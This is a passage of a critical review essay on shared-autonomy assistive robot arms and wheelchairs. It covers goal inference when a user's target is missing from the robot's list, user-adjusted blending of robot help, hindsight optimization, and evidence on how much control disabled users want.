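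The obvious objection is that this makes the person adapt to the model. In AI research, alignment usually means making a system act on what people want. If people instead learn to act as the system predicts, its predictions improve without its model of them getting any better. This is also hardest on the users least able to adapt, because a person with a tremor or poor breath control may be unable to behave like the efficient user the model assumes.

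People adapt to every tool they use, and some of this adaptation is harmless. Users who learn that a sideways push gives the robot more information about their goal than a forward one are changing their signal but not their goal, like someone speaking clearly on a bad phone line. It would be different if they stopped reaching for things they wanted because the robot never recognized those goals. Gopinath's proposal doesn't distinguish between these cases, though he also writes that it is sometimes better to leave the human in control.

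### When the goal isn't on the list

More informative commands don't help if the user's goal isn't on the robot's list. Suppose the list contains a cup and a bowl, but the user is reaching for a phone. Their path so far has a likelihood of 0.002 if the goal is the cup and 0.0001 if it is the bowl. Both goals explain the path poorly, but after dividing by the total, the robot gives the cup a probability of 95%. Mutual information doesn't solve this, because it also measures uncertainty only among the listed goals.

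*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem with a method called CASA. Jain and Argall fitted the rationality index β to each person, whereas CASA uses it to measure how well each goal explains the user's actions. The robot compares the user's path with the best path to each goal. β is high for a goal if the user has strayed little from the best path to it, given the time elapsed. If β is low for every goal, the user's real goal is probably missing from the robot's list.

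The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β for the most likely goal, or zero if β is 1 or less, so a β of 4 gives it 75%. When no task on the robot's list fits, the user steers alone and can then demonstrate the new task, which the robot adds to the list.

In one test, Zurek and colleagues moved a simulated arm straight towards an unlisted goal. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. A rule based on that belief would have taken all control away from the user, but CASA left the user in full control. Eleven people then steered the arm with a keyboard. On unlisted tasks, they used significantly less effort and made smaller errors with CASA than with a standard blending method, though before CASA learned the new task it was practically the same as no help. After five demonstrations of each task, CASA reduced the effort needed to reach the new goal and to pour.

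If one of Argall's users gives very noisy commands while heading for a listed goal, CASA can treat the goal as new and withdraw help from the person who most needs it. A model of the person's interface errors, like the one from 2021, could help distinguish poor breath control from a new goal. That model can in turn treat a deliberate but unexpected command as an error, so the two methods would complement each other.

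Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, do without the list. Their robot learns from tasks that the user repeats, such as opening the fridge, and imitates what the user did before. A separate network checks whether the current motion resembles past ones, and returns control to the user if it doesn't. They also show how a fixed list can fail, using a robot whose list held only a notepad and a roll of tape. When a person tried to open a drawer, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted the notepad, and its commands opposed the person's until the arm got stuck.

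Ten non-disabled people tested SARI with a joystick. On known goals, they needed about as little effort with SARI as with the method that used a list. On new tasks, the robot began to help after three to six repetitions. In simulation, SARI learned up to 20 goals without getting worse, but its performance fell as the number of more complex skills approached eight. It also can't help the first time a user does a task, when the user may find it hardest.

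### Asking the user

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, let a robot list possible goals as it operates. In *CASPER*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) use one such model to propose tasks from the camera image while the user steers. A second model picks the task that best fits the user's movements. The robot runs the second model several times in parallel and suggests a task only if enough of the answers agree. The user then confirms or rejects the suggestion with a key.

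Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER on a mobile robot for tasks with several steps and succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% with no help and 45.0% with a Bayesian method that appears to be Jain and Argall's. The comparison puts the Bayesian method at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues used the version that relies only on distance to the objects, without the user's commands, and chose tasks that call for common sense, such as recognizing that pasta goes in a pot even when a laptop is nearer. Still, people did much worse with it than with no help, which shows how much confident wrong guesses can hurt performance outside a tidy table of known objects. CASPER ran on GPT-4o, the same outdated model that Tao used.

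*Assistron* (2026) uses a pretrained model to generate the robot's movements from images and language. The user's commands steer the model when they matter most, and the model needs no retraining.

Gopinath and colleagues didn't compare nudging with asking the user a question like CASPER's. With two equally likely goals, the robot could ask "The cup?" and let the user sip for yes or puff for no. If the interface flips 10% of the answers, the reply gives 0.53 bits, the same as an action in the best state in the earlier example, and the robot wouldn't have to move or change mode to get it. With many goals, a yes or no about one of them reveals less, and frequent questions would be tiresome. But for a short list, nudging would be better than asking only if it saved the user more than the one breath needed to answer.

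## Letting users decide how much the robot helps

Once the robot has inferred that the user wants the cup, it still has to determine how much of the reaching to do. In their 2020 study, Gopinath and Argall capped the robot's share of the blend at 70% for every user. But someone who tires quickly may want the arm to do nearly everything, while another person with the same injury may prefer to steer, even if it is slower. The right amount of help can also change as a person's condition worsens or improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall proposed that users set the amount of help themselves.

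### Why the user should do the optimizing

Their argument starts from optimal control, the branch of mathematics that looks for the commands that reach a target at the lowest cost. Researchers have used it to explain how people move their own arms, for instance by assuming that the brain keeps the motion as smooth as possible. Gopinath and colleagues reason that a person steering a robot arm is also minimizing some cost, which they write as

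J = h(final state) + ∫ k(state, command) dt

The term h penalizes finishing in the wrong place, such as beside the cup, and k adds up penalties along the way, such as those for time and energy. Because the user's and the robot's commands are treated as given, only the parameters of the blending curve can be adjusted. With a complete formula for J, a computer could search for the parameter values that minimize J.

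Nobody has that formula, because a user may care about comfort and independence as well as time and energy. Time and energy are easy to measure, but it isn't clear how many seconds comfort or independence is worth. Gopinath and colleagues point to earlier systems whose designers did write down a cost function. Those systems improved performance, but users had mixed feelings about them. Gopinath's group therefore leaves J unwritten and has the user adjust the robot until it behaves as the user wants. The user only needs to notice whether the last change was an improvement, not describe the cost function.

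This is the weakest step in the argument. The method requires people to do something close to finding the best possible setting, which is much harder than recognizing that one setting is better than another.

In 2022, Gopinath argued for the approach over methods that learn a person's preferences from data, which can take a lot of resources and can do harm if they learn the wrong preferences. Gopinath compared it to a car's air conditioning, where a driver can ask for slightly cooler air without the car having to work out their mood and what they are wearing. But temperature is easier to adjust than a blending curve, because it is a single quantity that the driver feels directly. The effect of a blending curve depends on how confident the robot is, which the user can't see.

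### From words to a blending curve

In this study, the input to the blending curve was a confidence score for each candidate goal:

c = w₁ · (user command · robot command) + w₂ · e^(−d)

The first part measures how well the user's command agrees with the one the robot would give to reach that goal. The second measures nearness, where d is the distance from the hand to the target. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the task, and the robot helps the user reach the goal with the highest score.

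Unlike the probabilities in a belief over goals, these scores don't have to sum to one. Two objects side by side could both score about 0.8, and the robot would give strong help towards whichever was slightly ahead. A belief would be split about evenly between them, which better represents the robot's uncertainty.

Users changed the curve by saying "more", "less", "little more" or "little less". Each request shifted some or all of the three parameters: the confidence at which help starts (ρ₁), the confidence at which it peaks (ρ₂) and the maximum help (ρ₃). The steps began at 0.1, or half that for a "little" request. They halved whenever the user reversed direction, to keep the setting from swinging back and forth.

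Here is what each request would do to a curve that starts at 0.3, peaks at 0.7 and has a maximum of 0.6:

| Request | New ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ | α at confidence 0.3 | α at confidence 0.5 | α at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| More | 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Little more | 0.35, 0.65, 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Little less | 0.30, 0.75, 0.55 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
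| Less | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Asking for "less" lowers both the maximum help and the confidence threshold at which help starts, so the user can get more help early in a reach, when confidence is low. At a confidence of 0.5, "less" also leaves slightly more help than "little less" does. Gopinath's dissertation gives the same mapping.

### What people chose

Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tested the method with a joystick and a Kinova MICO arm. After trying the arm with no help and at three preset levels, each person asked for changes and repeated the task until they were satisfied, which took 10 minutes on average. They then did three recorded trials each at the minimum, the maximum and their own setting. Everyone did this for two tasks, reaching for a mug or box and bringing a spoon to one of two bowls, for a total of 34 rounds of customization.

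In 7 of the 34 rounds, people were at least one standard error slower with their chosen setting than with maximum help. In 14 rounds, they switched modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people weren't simply trying to save time or effort, since they had already tried the maximum setting and could have kept it.

That conclusion is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. With three trials per setting, two equally fast settings would differ by that much in the same direction in about six of 34 rounds by chance. The paper gives no margin for the mode switches, and without one, chance could also explain 14 out of 34.

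The changes between the two tasks are more convincing. Participants started the second round of customization from the setting they had chosen in the first. The injured participants then raised the level of help (p = 0.020), while the uninjured ones lowered it (p = 0.006), even though they then performed worse. The uninjured participants gave up performance to get more control, so they were clearly not just minimizing time. The injured participants may have wanted more help because of their injuries, as Gopinath and colleagues suggest, or because they were tired by the end of a session that lasted up to 90 minutes.

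Gopinath and colleagues also report that customization made the two groups' completion times statistically equivalent. The difference was significant with no help, minimum help and maximum help (p = 0.027 for the maximum), but not with the chosen settings (p = 0.096). The last result means the study couldn't rule out chance as the explanation for the remaining gap. With only four injured participants, that doesn't show that the groups performed equally well. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal and then test whether the gap was that small. The gap also narrowed partly because the uninjured participants chose less help and slowed down.

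Practice could account for some of the injured group's improvement. They became faster and switched modes less between the first task and the second, but only at their chosen settings. If practice were the whole explanation, their times at the minimum and maximum settings should have improved too, although a group of four is too small to rule out that explanation. They had also practiced more at settings close to the ones they chose, because they repeated the task there during the customization period.

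A human operator did part of the optimizing, listening to users' requests and entering the changes. The published list of phrases gives only examples, so the operator may have had to interpret others. In the final questionnaire, people rated the usefulness of the assistance as a whole at 5.9 out of 7, but they didn't compare their own setting with the presets, so the study can't show that customizing made them more satisfied.

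### Is a chosen setting the best one?

Everyone in the study settled on a level of assistance, which Gopinath and colleagues take as a sign that each person has an optimal one. But people also stop searching when they are tired or when the result is good enough. A better test would start the same person at several levels and check whether they settle on the same one each time.

To remove the operator, Jain and Argall designed a knob, a slider and two kinds of push-button control after consulting an occupational therapist and a quadriplegic user (*An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*). The control could change how soon help peaks, change its maximum, or set the blending factor α directly. They planned experiments but reported none. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) describe their system as the first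 to put direct control of α into practice. They gave 24 people a dial that they could turn at any time while using a robot arm to grasp a bottle or a golf ball.

The dial started at 0.5, and the average setting stayed at or close to that in 53.6% of trials. In two thirds of trials, people never changed the setting during the task. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the choices, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. Gopinath and colleagues avoided the attention problem by having people customize the assistance between trials, but their participants also began from a preset level.

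Collier and colleagues also found that people could usually feel a difference in α of 0.2 but not 0.1. At the confidence levels in the table above, the "little" requests change α by less than 0.06, and the steps get smaller each time the user reverses direction. So some participants in the 2016 study may have stopped asking for changes because they could no longer feel them.

### Helping before the goal is clear

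However high the user sets the maximum, a blending curve gives no help until confidence passes the lower threshold. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, argue that the robot shouldn't have to pick a goal before it helps. It can choose the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

expected cost(a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(a)

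Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of making movement a now and then completing goal g as well as possible.

Suppose a cup and a bowl are both 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot assigns them equal probability and tries to minimise the average distance left to travel. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead saves 9.6 centimetres whichever object the user wants. Moving the same distance towards the cup saves 10 centimetres if the user wants the cup and 8.5 if they want the bowl, or 9.2 on average. So the robot moves straight ahead and helps without knowing the goal. If the hand were directly between the two objects, no movement would help with both, and the robot would wait for the user.

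Finding the best movement would require the robot to plan for everything it might learn later, which takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut, hindsight optimization, which evaluates each movement as if the robot were about to learn the user's goal. The robot therefore never moves just to gain information. This is the opposite of nudging, and Javdani and colleagues consider it an advantage because earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers. However, Javdani and colleagues assume that the user gives commands continuously, which is unrealistic for someone using a sip-and-puff.

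They compared their method with blending in two experiments. In the first, 10 people with experience in robotics grasped objects using two joysticks. Participants were faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but felt less in control (p = 0.007). They also tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One participant admitted to being faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

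In the second experiment, 23 able-bodied people used a MICO arm with a two-axis joystick to position a fork over one of three bites of food. The new method beat both blending and unassisted control on success rate, time, mode switches and joystick movement. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 of the participants, eight of whom never switched modes with the new method. This time, people also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006), though they again felt less in control. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning, but blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average and was active only 31% of the time.

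Part of that advantage comes from comparison with a weak blending method. That method calculated confidence only from the distance to the nearest target, so it could provide little help early on. Gopinath and colleagues' score also counts agreement with the user's command, and their users could have lowered the threshold.

Javdani and colleagues have a second objection to blending, which customization doesn't resolve. If the user steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, averaging the two safe commands can send the robot straight into the glass. In their method, the robot chooses its movement after taking the user's command into account.

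Gopinath and colleagues can reply that Javdani's method relies on the kind of formula they distrust, a cost function that depends on distance and is the same for every user. In the grasping experiment, people who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements, which suggests that they would have reached differently. In the feeding experiment, the robot kept moving the fork back to where it estimated the food was, even when the user was trying to correct a small error. Javdani and colleagues suggest adapting the method to each user and reducing help when the user seems to be correcting the robot.

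The two approaches are compatible. The robot could choose its movements based on expected cost while the user sets how strongly it acts. Users would get help before their goal is clear, without all having to accept the same amount.

### How much control disabled users want

Javdani's experiments and Collier's dial study offer little evidence about the people these robots are for. Collier and colleagues found that people's sense of agency, their feeling of causing the movement, fell as the robot took over more of it, even though the hand's path got shorter. But they caution against applying this directly to disabled users, whose experience of agency may differ.

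The evidence from disabled people mostly favours letting users keep control. Collier and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injury used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but those who steered manually were more satisfied on average. Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm*, go further, calling attempts to make such arms autonomous futile for this group because users want to stay in control.

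Wheelchair users may feel differently about driving. When Jang, Li and Carrington interviewed ten of them about autonomous navigation, nine were willing to use it. This doesn't contradict the findings on robot arms, because a person who lets a wheelchair drive itself to the kitchen has still chosen to go there, and may not want the function on all the time. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) also notes that preferences vary with age, level of disability, living arrangements and familiarity with technology, which is a good reason not to fix one level of assistance for everybody.

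Being able to decide in advance how a robot behaves may matter as much as steering it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using four kinds of household robot. In their model, a robot acting autonomously lowered people's sense of agency by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, while an outsider programming or operating the robot lowered it by 2.0 points. People expected to keep much of their sense of agency when a robot they had taught acted by itself. They wanted more direct control when the stakes were higher, such as when making a snack for a child with allergies.

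This supports customization and suggests that the amount of help should depend on the task as well as the person. But the participants rated descriptions of robots they had never used, and Yang and colleagues didn't recruit disabled people specifically.

### Argall's own position

In 2015, Argall wrote that the laboratory's machines should make the human "more able" but "still ultimately in control". Argall expressed the same view in a lecture at a machine learning conference, reported in AIhub's *#ICML2020 invited talk* (2020), saying that most users don't want a fully autonomous machine and that the challenge is to fit the autonomy to each person. In *robotic wheelchair*, on the hospital's website, Argall imagines a therapist offering a choice of autonomy options when fitting a wheelchair, as therapists now do with seating.

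The laboratory's wheelchair takes over gradually when a collision is imminent and returns control as soon as it can, so the user is "ultimately in control" but not at every moment. Few users would object to this, but it means the designer has already decided that safety comes before the user's command.

The AIhub report also describes plans to have adaptive algorithms do some of the customization, so that the robot wouldn't have to keep asking whether the user wants more or less help. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes modern systems as moving in this direction. This would save users effort, but the algorithm needs some measure of what the user wants, which is the problem the 2016 method was meant to avoid. Argall also pointed out that the person and the robot adapt to each other, so neither has a fixed target. How to deal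 with this was still an open question.

The conflict is clearest in rehabilitation, where Argall considers recovering lost movement better than having a clever machine. In the project with Mussa-Ivaldi, the robot is meant to start with most of the control and give it up as the person becomes more skilled, ideally until they control the arm alone. The customization method would give a skilled user more help if they asked for it, while the rehabilitation method would withhold it to make them practise. Someone may want to practise in the morning and just want to eat at lunchtime, so both methods can be right for the same person on the same day. If the user is to stay ultimately in control, they should choose between the two.
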